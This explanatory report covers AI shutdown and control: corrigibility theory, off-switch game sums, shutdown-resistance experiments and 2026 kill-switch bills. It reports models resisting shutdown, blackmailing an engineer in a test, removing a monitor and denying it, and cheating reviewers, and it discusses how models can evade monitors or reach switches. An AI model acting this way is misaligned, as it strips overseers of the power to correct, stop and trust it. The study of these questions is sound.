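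The full set-up only partly mitigated sycophancy, closing 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap in two runs. In a separate trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on a set of simulated audits, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model is likely to undergo.

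The agents doing the repairs also needed supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it misled the reviewer that approved methods. None of the cheating produced a method the study reported as its best.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest agents may produce research that looks convincing but contains a systematic mistake nobody notices, leaving the developer confident in a model that it has not repaired. They expect this mainly in work that people find hard to check. The ten failures avoid much of the problem because each has tests with measurable results, but a fault hidden behind an unknown cue has no such test.

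Retraining therefore seems a fairly dependable way to reduce misbehaviour that testers can produce on demand. If they can't produce it, the test results may be the same whether retraining has removed the misbehaviour or left it hidden.

### Options once a developer catches a model

Finding a repair is even harder if the model has been deliberately working against its developer. The options AI control researchers discuss for a model caught doing this are broadly to withdraw it, study it, retrain it, or keep using it under restrictions. Catching one instance is evidence that the model's other instances would also work against the developer.

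Withdrawing the model is the safest choice if the developer has a trusted replacement, though a company might not accept the cost. The developer can continue investigating the model after withdrawal by keeping a copy of its weights on isolated machines.

Before changing that copy, researchers can repeat the incident with small changes to the prompt to look for what triggered the behaviour. If they find the trigger, they can include it in later training and tests. Retraining the only copy first could suppress the behaviour they need to examine. However, a model may recognise the investigation as a test and behave well throughout.

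Retraining can teach a model to avoid detection. If the developer penalises the model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, it can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. As a precaution, the developer can keep a second detection method out of training and use it only to check the result. That check becomes less reliable if the developer keeps choosing whichever version passes it. Chen and colleagues used their hidden test to choose between leading methods, so they relied on separate simulated audits for the final check.

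Keeping the model in use under restrictions preserves some of its value. The developer could limit it to approved users and low-stakes work, take away its tools, and have people or a trusted model check its output. This is reasonable when the checkers can recognise bad work and nothing irreversible happens before they review it. It is a poor choice for writing security software, for example, where a deliberate flaw may be too subtle for them to find.

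O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, before a developer returns a repaired model to full service. They also want "an extremely high bar" for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. Some models might never meet it. They advise developers to write exceptions into service contracts that guarantee a minimum uptime, because a developer that owes its customers a working model has a reason to decide too early that it is safe.

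## Whether AI models resist being shut down

If a developer catches a model working against it and tries to withdraw the model, the model may interfere. Theorists expected this problem long before anyone could test for it. They argued that a model could resist shutdown simply because it has a goal it can't achieve once it is off, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

### Why almost any goal favours staying on

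Omohundro (2008) claimed that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. He later condensed the argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): a robot whose goal is to play good chess cannot play once it is off, so it should try to stay on. The same reasoning applies to fetching coffee or curing a disease, so philosophers call staying on an "instrumental" goal, one that serves many others. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes such goals as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

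*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Such a system tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and keeps itself and any new systems it builds open to correction. The philosopher Thornley defines the narrower "shutdown problem" as that of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

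The obvious solution is to reward the agent for shutting down, but Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward causes trouble. Suppose that an agent gets 10 points for finishing its work and s points for shutting down when someone presses the button, which will happen with probability 0.5. By spending 1 point of its work, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its average results are

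leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × s = 5 + 0.5s

prevent the pressing: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × s = 8.1 + 0.1s

cause the pressing: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × s = 0.9 + 0.9s.

If the agent's reward for being shut down is below 7.75, it does best by preventing the shutdown. If the reward is above 10.25, it does best by provoking one, perhaps by misbehaving until its programmers shut it down. Between those values, it leaves the button alone. If the agent could influence the button without losing any reward, only a shutdown reward of exactly 10 would work. An agent balanced this way is indifferent to the button, so it has no reason to keep the button working. In 2015, Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements.

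The argument that an AI agent would resist shutdown assumes that the agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its goal, that shutdown would reduce its chances of achieving that goal, and that it is capable enough to find a way to prevent shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that a simple program stops when someone presses the shutdown button, because it can't consider alternatives.

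Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals at once. If one of them is to respect what people want, it may outweigh the advantage of staying on, so we can't conclude that the agent would resist shutdown without specifying its goals and their weights. He also observes that a global catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals would have a reason not to resist a shutdown that prevented one. This second objection is weaker for smaller harms. An agent that resisted being stopped halfway through wiping a company's database would be a serious problem even if it didn't threaten humanity.

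### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, the machine tries to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields on average

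0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

A perfectly informed person would allow the good action and veto the bad one, which would then yield 0, so deferring yields

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The machine therefore gains 4 points on average by leaving the switch alone, because the person's decision gives it new information. This is true even if the machine places no value on the switch itself.

People make mistakes, however. If the person wrongly vetoes a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability e, deferring yields

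0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e.

Deferring yields more than 4 only if e is below one third. If the person decided by tossing a coin, deferring would yield 2, so the machine would do better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

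The same sums show what confidence does. If the machine gives the action a probability p of being good, deferring is better only when

e < 2(1 − p) / (2 − p).

A machine that is 80 per cent sure gains by deferring as long as the error rate is below a third. For one that is 95 per cent sure, the error rate must be below 10 per cent. The limit falls to about 2 per cent for one that is 99 per cent sure, and a machine that is certain never gains by deferring.

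A machine that bypasses human oversight when it is confident would be harmless if its confidence were always justified. Suppose that it is 99 per cent sure its action is good, but the true probability is 0.8, and that the person overseeing it errs one time in ten. The machine bypasses the person because it estimates an expected payoff of 9.7 from acting and 8.89 from deferring. At the true probability, acting yields only 4 and deferring yields 6.8. The machine is trying to help, but its overconfidence leads it to remove a check that would have improved the expected result.

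Later work on the off-switch game has mostly confirmed that uncertainty matters, but has also shown that it is a fragile safeguard. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people with limited powers of reasoning and find that a system's uncertainty about what they want is necessary, but not sufficient, for it to leave its off switch enabled. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that if programmers make a mistake in describing the possible goals, the incentive to obey a shutdown instruction can disappear. Soares and colleagues had earlier made a similar point with the example of a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would collect evidence on the question, but it would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging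 them.

The off-switch game also describes a machine designed around explicit probabilities and values, whereas developers train today's language models on text and rewards. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is somewhat closer to how these models are trained. It treats the off-switch game as a special case of a longer interaction in which a machine repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and its incentive to ask comes from the rewards it has learned.

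Training can also create resistance, because a machine that loses rewards whenever someone interrupts it may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that some standard learning methods don't teach a machine to prevent or seek interruptions, and that engineers can easily modify others to have the same property.

### Palisade's maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research ran the best-known experiments on whether language models resist being shut down. As Thorstad describes the set-up, a model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

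Palisade tested thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives a lower figure of 79 in 100 trials for o3, so the rate seems to depend somewhat on the version of the test.

An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When Palisade added that Grok 4 should shut down even if this interfered with its task, the rate was 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told the model that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

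Grok 4's rate of resistance rose to 97 per cent when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, according to News Ghana. This was unexpected because developers usually train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models also resisted more often when Palisade told them that, after the shutdown, "you will never run again".

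### Ambiguous instructions or self-preservation

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a less dramatic explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They argued that the user had given the model two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, without making clear which took priority.

Researchers tested this by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several instructions in an environment similar to Palisade's. They used a stricter measure than Palisade did, counting anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless attempt to submit the answers early.

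| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| To comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
| That complying comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down after handing in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with each of the last three instructions. The last row is the most informative because it removes the conflict between finishing the problems and allowing shutdown, instead of settling which comes first. A model with a strong drive to survive should resist shutdown just as much after finishing the problems, but these models stopped when they had nothing left to finish.

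Gemini's written reasoning also suggested confusion about the test. In 89 per cent of the runs in which it had a warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the environment shows a danger of accidents from unclear instructions and gives little evidence of models pursuing an agenda of their own. They don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of runs.

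Palisade's researchers agreed with more of this than the public argument suggested. They also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete the task, and deny ever having claimed that models have a general will to survive. But they object that not every model they tested stopped resisting completely when told that shutdown takes precedence. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment, it worked less well than their own. According to Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, it was still unknown in September 2026 why some resistance persisted.

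The remaining disagreement is about what a task-completion drive implies. In the discussion below Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, a critic argued that this drive is what Omohundro predicted, because the model works out that staying on serves whatever goal it has been given. The critic's view was that a clearer instruction fixes only one case, and developers can't list every undesirable action that might help with a task. One of the post's authors replied that a model that adopts a goal from its instructions is much less worrying than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can also put limits into the instructions.

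The critic has the better case on stopping a model, because an operator whose agent won't stop still has a problem even if the agent only wanted to finish its work. The paper's distinction between unclear instructions and a lasting goal matters more for the remedy. If unclear instructions cause the problem, better ones are easy to write, but a model with a lasting goal might follow them only while it had to.

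Some evidence is hard to explain by ambiguous instructions. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company and learned from e-mails that an engineer planned to replace it. It threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in about 84 per cent of cases, according to News Ghana. A reader of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed out that Anthropic had also found that most models resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and doubts that the situation was real. The scenarios were extreme, so the results are a poor guide to how often models resist shutdown in ordinary work.

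### Current models

Most of the models in those tests are now old. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested seven newer ones. It took recordings of agents doing ordinary software work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how the model replied. Some recordings came from two standard collections of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and others from the conversations of real programmers. The six kinds of request ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had used 95 per cent of its token budget. Each kind was tried at ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

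The models could use a digital signature to check whether a request came from the authorised operator. Under these conditions they failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the programmers' conversations. Biyani and colleagues also ran fewer tests without the signature check, and some in which they hid a false stop request in a file or query result that the agent had to read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, where the models differed most.

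| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

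The last two columns show why training models to obey every stop request is a poor solution. Without a signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped for its operator but also for most of the false requests, so anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could halt it. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. General Power raised the risk of false stop requests when he objected that an enemy could "dud" a missile through its abort signal. Signatures seem to reduce the trade-off considerably, though the instructions for using them also told the models that they could stop, which may account for part of the improvement.

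In the programmers' conversations, 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature on the shutdown request and learned that it was genuine. Some models explained that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated the budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly, before the budget ran out. In most failures on the standard tasks, the model neither refused nor asked for a delay but simply issued its next command, so a monitor that looks only for refusals would miss these failures.

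The best-behaved models are now very reliable in this kind of test. In the programmers' conversations, which AI judges found hardest to recognise as tests, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 stopped every time. But a company may run thousands of agents at once. At the rates measured on Terminal-Bench, about 30 of 10,000 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol would carry on after being asked to stop, as would about 1,170 of 10,000 running Qwen 3.8 27B.

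Grok 4.6's low rates do not prove that xAI has eliminated the resistance Palisade found in Grok 4, because the tests measure different things. Biyani and colleagues recorded only a model's reply to a request and blocked any commands it issued, whereas the models in Palisade's tests could access the shutdown mechanism. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that a model would also get a perfect score in ShutdownMod if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

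In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an internal model in real use as a researcher's assistant had prepared for its own shutdown. The model had read in a Slack conversation that an update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job that would restart it, but dropped the idea. Instead it left handover notes, warned the researcher, asked for a missing access key, and moved itself to the new environment once it had the key. Inc. Russia reports that the model's reasoning mentioned the user's need for an agent that was always running, which again looks more like concern for the task than for itself. OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams didn't consider this misalignment, but thought such preparations could make other incidents worse. The account comes only from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has checked it.

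### Asking a model to stop and making it stop

Even a clear request to stop relies on the model's cooperation, so it fails if the model resists it, misreads it or takes it for a forgery. An operator can stop a hosted model without its cooperation by refusing its requests for computing power or using another external control. These controls work equally well on a model that would have complied with a request to stop in 5 per cent of cases and one that would have complied in all of them.

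A model can block an external stop only if it can reach the switch. In Palisade's test it could, because the shutdown mechanism was in the same environment as the maths problems. A developer can avoid this by keeping the switch on a separate system, under credentials that the agent neither has nor can steal. Protecting those credentials is harder than it sounds. In July, OpenAI's agents read the credentials for the company's own security tool. A model can also persuade the person who holds the switch that nothing is wrong, and if it has already copied itself elsewhere, the switch won't stop the copy.

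Using both kinds of stop is better than using either alone, but the improvement is easy to overstate. If a request failed 11.7 per cent of the time and an external stop 1 per cent of the time, both would fail in

0.117 × 0.01 ≈ 0.12 per cent

of cases, provided that the failures were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that resists a request is also the kind most likely to have tampered with the external switch beforehand.

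If an agent is only mistaken, it helps to ask it to stop before cutting it off. The agent can then close its files, leave a database in a usable state and list the programs it has started. The operator can give it a few seconds to do this, then cut it off regardless of its reply. If the agent may be working against its operator, it is safer to cut it off without asking first, because the request would warn it. Staff should also plan the stop somewhere the agent can't read, unlike the Slack conversation in OpenAI's case.

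Operators also have to confirm independently that a model has stopped, and should give little weight to the model's own claim that it has. According to Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them*, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring safeguard during a coding task on 6 October and then denied doing so.

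## Who decides to stop an AI system, and at what cost

Even an off-switch that a model cannot tamper with works only if someone decides to use it. For most commercial models, the developer makes that decision, and it earns money while the model runs. Several American bills would also let the government order a shutdown. That could help when a developer hesitates, but it raises the questions of who might misuse the power and who would pay for a mistaken shutdown.

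### Why a working switch may go unused

In Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, Steve Newman compares stopping an AI system with OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023. OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but soon gave in to pressure and reinstated him. Some of the pressure came from senior employees, who were about to receive multi-million-dollar payments from a share sale that his departure would have ended. The sale reportedly valued the company at $86 billion.

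Newman expects similar pressure on anyone who tries to switch off a profitable model. Shareholders, employees and customers know exactly what they would lose, while the benefit, a somewhat lower chance of an uncertain disaster, is spread over everyone. A correct decision to switch off a model may also leave no proof that it was correct. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the delay was justified.

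An invented example shows how a developer can reach the wrong decision without any bad faith. Suppose that a warning about a model has a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that the model would then do $5 billion of harm. The developer would bear a tenth of that through lawsuits and lost business. Switching the model off would cost the developer $10 million and its customers $15 million. The expected harm is

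to everyone: 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

to the developer: 0.01 × 0.1 × $5 billion = $5 million.

For society as a whole, stopping the model is worth the cost of $25 million. But the developer would spend $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, so it is better off keeping the model running.

People also tend to put the decision off, since waiting for one more piece of evidence usually seems reasonable. Newman's example is NASA's Artemis I rocket, which managers left on the launch pad in 2022 while they watched the weather forecasts. By the time it was clear that a hurricane was coming, they could no longer move the rocket indoors.

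Stopping a system takes longer when more than one company controls it. Newman points out that an engineer who wanted to switch off GPT-4 in 2023 would have needed Microsoft's help, because Microsoft ran its own service with the model. Even a company acting alone can make mistakes. Microsoft switched off its chatbot Tay 16 hours after releasing it in 2016, then accidentally switched it on again about a week later.

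A reader commenting on the essay disputes the comparison with OpenAI's board, arguing that people turned against the board because it had no real reason to dismiss Altman, and that a shutdown with a good reason would last. The reader is partly right, and Newman counts the lack of a compelling explanation among the board's mistakes. But the first evidence that a model is dangerous will often be ambiguous. For example, a hacking test seemed to explain OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026.

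Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI control group Redwood Research, doubted in 2024 that catching a model trying to escape would be enough to make its developer stop using it. He imagined a company that already relies on its AI for much of its research. Staff might dismiss a single attempt as a quirk of training, warn that a competitor is close behind, and suggest training the behaviour away.

### What developers stopped in 2026

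Developers behaved better in 2026 than one might expect from these arguments. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training and evaluations after incidents with their models. OpenAI also shut down the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, along with the models derived from it. The agents had left their test environment to solve an exercise. That is less alarming than a model copying its own weights, so OpenAI acted on weaker evidence than Shlegeris had imagined.

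When a developer pauses training or an evaluation, it loses time and perhaps its lead over competitors, but its products stay on sale. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped the unreleased model involved but kept selling the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. The extra safeguards for customers gave OpenAI a reason besides revenue to keep that model on sale, but the decision was also in its financial interest.

Public attention may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI began to stop its agents, and OpenAI could hardly have defended letting them continue once it knew they were responsible. A developer that catches a model misbehaving before it harms an outsider faces much less pressure to stop it.

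Two withdrawals affected customers. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it had an acceptable older version ready. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the government ordered it to, though it disputed that this was necessary. Neither case shows what a developer would do if its best-selling model seemed to be working against it and no good replacement existed.

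### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed American proposal on stopping AI systems is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it on 23 July. They cited the attack on Hugging Face, but their draft is dated 13 July, three days before the company disclosed the attack (Virtualization Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*, 2026).

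The bill would give the secretary of homeland security 90 days from its enactment to issue rules. Under these, the companies it covers would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference of a model;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the secretary considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which closely matches the scheme of O'Brien and colleagues. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the ability to throttle a model as a requirement, but the bill only obliges the secretary to consider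 requiring it.

A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The term includes four kinds of event:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
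- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. A coding agent that quietly disabled a monitor could therefore cause a covered incident without damaging anything. This makes early intervention possible, but it might also produce many reports about minor events.

After consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, the secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of its activity), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then have to verify that the company had complied, through an audit, telemetry, an inspection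 or another forensic review.

Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators. The outside check could reveal mistakes in a company's own shutdown, such as the checkpoint OpenAI overlooked in July.

A company would have 48 hours after an order to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

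Breaking the rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and disobeying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* gives the second figure as a limit per violation, but the text sets it for each day. Over a year, the higher penalty would come to

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

If a model earned more than that, its owner could in theory lose less money by paying the fine than by switching the model off, although lower running costs would offset some of the loss from a shutdown. The attorney general could also ask a court to intervene.

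The bill has a generous exception for faulty equipment. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could find out during an emergency that its switch didn't work and still avoid a penalty. The bill also doesn't require companies to rehearse a shutdown, though the secretary might add this requirement in the rules. Newman recommends regular rehearsals.

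### Which models and incidents the bill would reach

The bill applies only when two conditions both hold. First, the computing power used to develop the model must be worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Second, the company must offer the model to others through a hosted service or something similar, and the company and its affiliates together must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

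The bill would therefore not cover a company that used its only large model internally. It is less clear whether the bill would cover an internal model at a company that also sells a qualifying one. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the bill's text puts that condition in its definition of the company. Its definition of the technology mentions only the cost of computing, so once a company qualified through one model, its duties could extend to an unreleased model whose computing cost was high enough. A company might reply that each model has to qualify separately, and the wording leaves some room for that argument.

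The revenue test also delays coverage. If a new company released its first large model in January 2027, the bill would not cover the company before 2028, however successful the model was. An established developer might already be covered because of an older model.

The bill probably would not have covered the July attack, although Lieu's office claims that it addresses that incident. The bill covers only incidents that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast notes that the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. DW also doubts that the proposed mechanism would stop a product in testing.

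A court could decide either way on whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts as red-teaming or "other structured testing" under the bill. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an attack on another company over the internet was plainly not controlled. But it leaves "other structured testing" undefined, and the agents were still taking a structured test when they broke in.

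Lieu's office makes the same claim about Fable 5, but the case looks weaker there. Researchers had found a way past the model's filter, which doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. The model had been on sale for three days, so Anthropic had earned nothing from it in 2025.

The secretary could close some of these gaps when updating the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires every year. But the bill doesn't let the secretary change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to narrow the testing exclusion itself. Some exclusion is sensible, because a developer that had to report every bad result might test less. Limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment would protect ordinary testing and still require developers to report an attack like the one in July.

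Even full coverage would probably not have protected Hugging Face. If the 27 June alert had started the 15-day reporting period, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents broke in.

### Legal powers in Europe and California

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping an unreleased research model.

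In 2024, California came close to adopting a broader rule in a bill known as SB 1047. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies controlled by others. The bill had no revenue test and covered models before release, so it would have applied to a sufficiently large model used only inside a company.

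Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill judged models by size and cost when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The AI Kill Switch Act also uses the cost of computing as a threshold, so his first objection applies to it too.

A state can also set conditions on the AI it buys. In September 2026, Governor Tina Kotek of Oregon ordered officials to develop safeguards for the state's AI purchases and to consider a kill switch for certain systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Such conditions apply only to suppliers that want the state's business, but they don't require Congress to act.

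### The American bills in December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. A bill that has not passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced.

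On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to speed up his AI Emergency Button Act. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request by objecting, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill can still return by other procedures, according to the Turkish report *ABD Senatosunda, "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

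Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a frontier developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)). The bill would cover internal models and let the secretary act before an incident. Its sponsors introduced it in July, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

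The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban AI that surpasses people and create a federal department that could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

| Law or bill | Who could order a stop | Does it reach a model used only internally? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
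| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | Perhaps, if the company also sells a qualifying model | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senate) | The company | Probably not, since Kennedy describes a rule for models on sale | Fast-track request blocked |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of commerce | Yes | Introduced, and under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Yes, it also regulates development | In committee |
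| EU AI Act | European Commission | Generally not before release | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer had to be able to stop its own copies | Yes, if large enough | Vetoed in 2024 |

A kill switch has supporters in both parties. MeriTalk reported that Lieu and Brett Guthrie, a Republican from Kentucky, both backed one at an event in October, and that both rejected slowing AI development. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post in their House leadership.

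Agreement on a wider law is much harder to reach. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. The FRONTIER Act faces a dispute over whether federal rules should override stricter state laws. Its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and may proceed without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that there was still no clear consensus in December and that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. The accord he signed with technology executives in September is voluntary.

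### Objections to a government switch

The most immediate objection is that a shutdown harms people who depend on the model. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt businesses overnight. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security thinks smaller companies are more exposed because they are likely to rely on the same few models, while large ones can pay for several. Both men's companies sell security products, but their concern is plausible.

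The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by directing the secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. A company that has tested a fallback model will also lose less from a shutdown. Newman would go further and exclude from critical services any AI system that might have to be shut down. That would make the decision to stop a system easier, but society would give up some of the most valuable uses of AI.

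Paul raised a broader worry about the economy, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews. Under the House bill they would not, unless the software's supplier met both the computing and the revenue tests. But if the software used a large model and the government ordered that model's developer to shut it down, the doctors would lose the software anyway.

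Kennedy objects to government control itself. In FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), he argues that the companies that own the models should control the kill switch. This would prevent a government from using it against a company or its customers. It would also leave the decision with the people Newman thinks have the strongest reasons not to stop.

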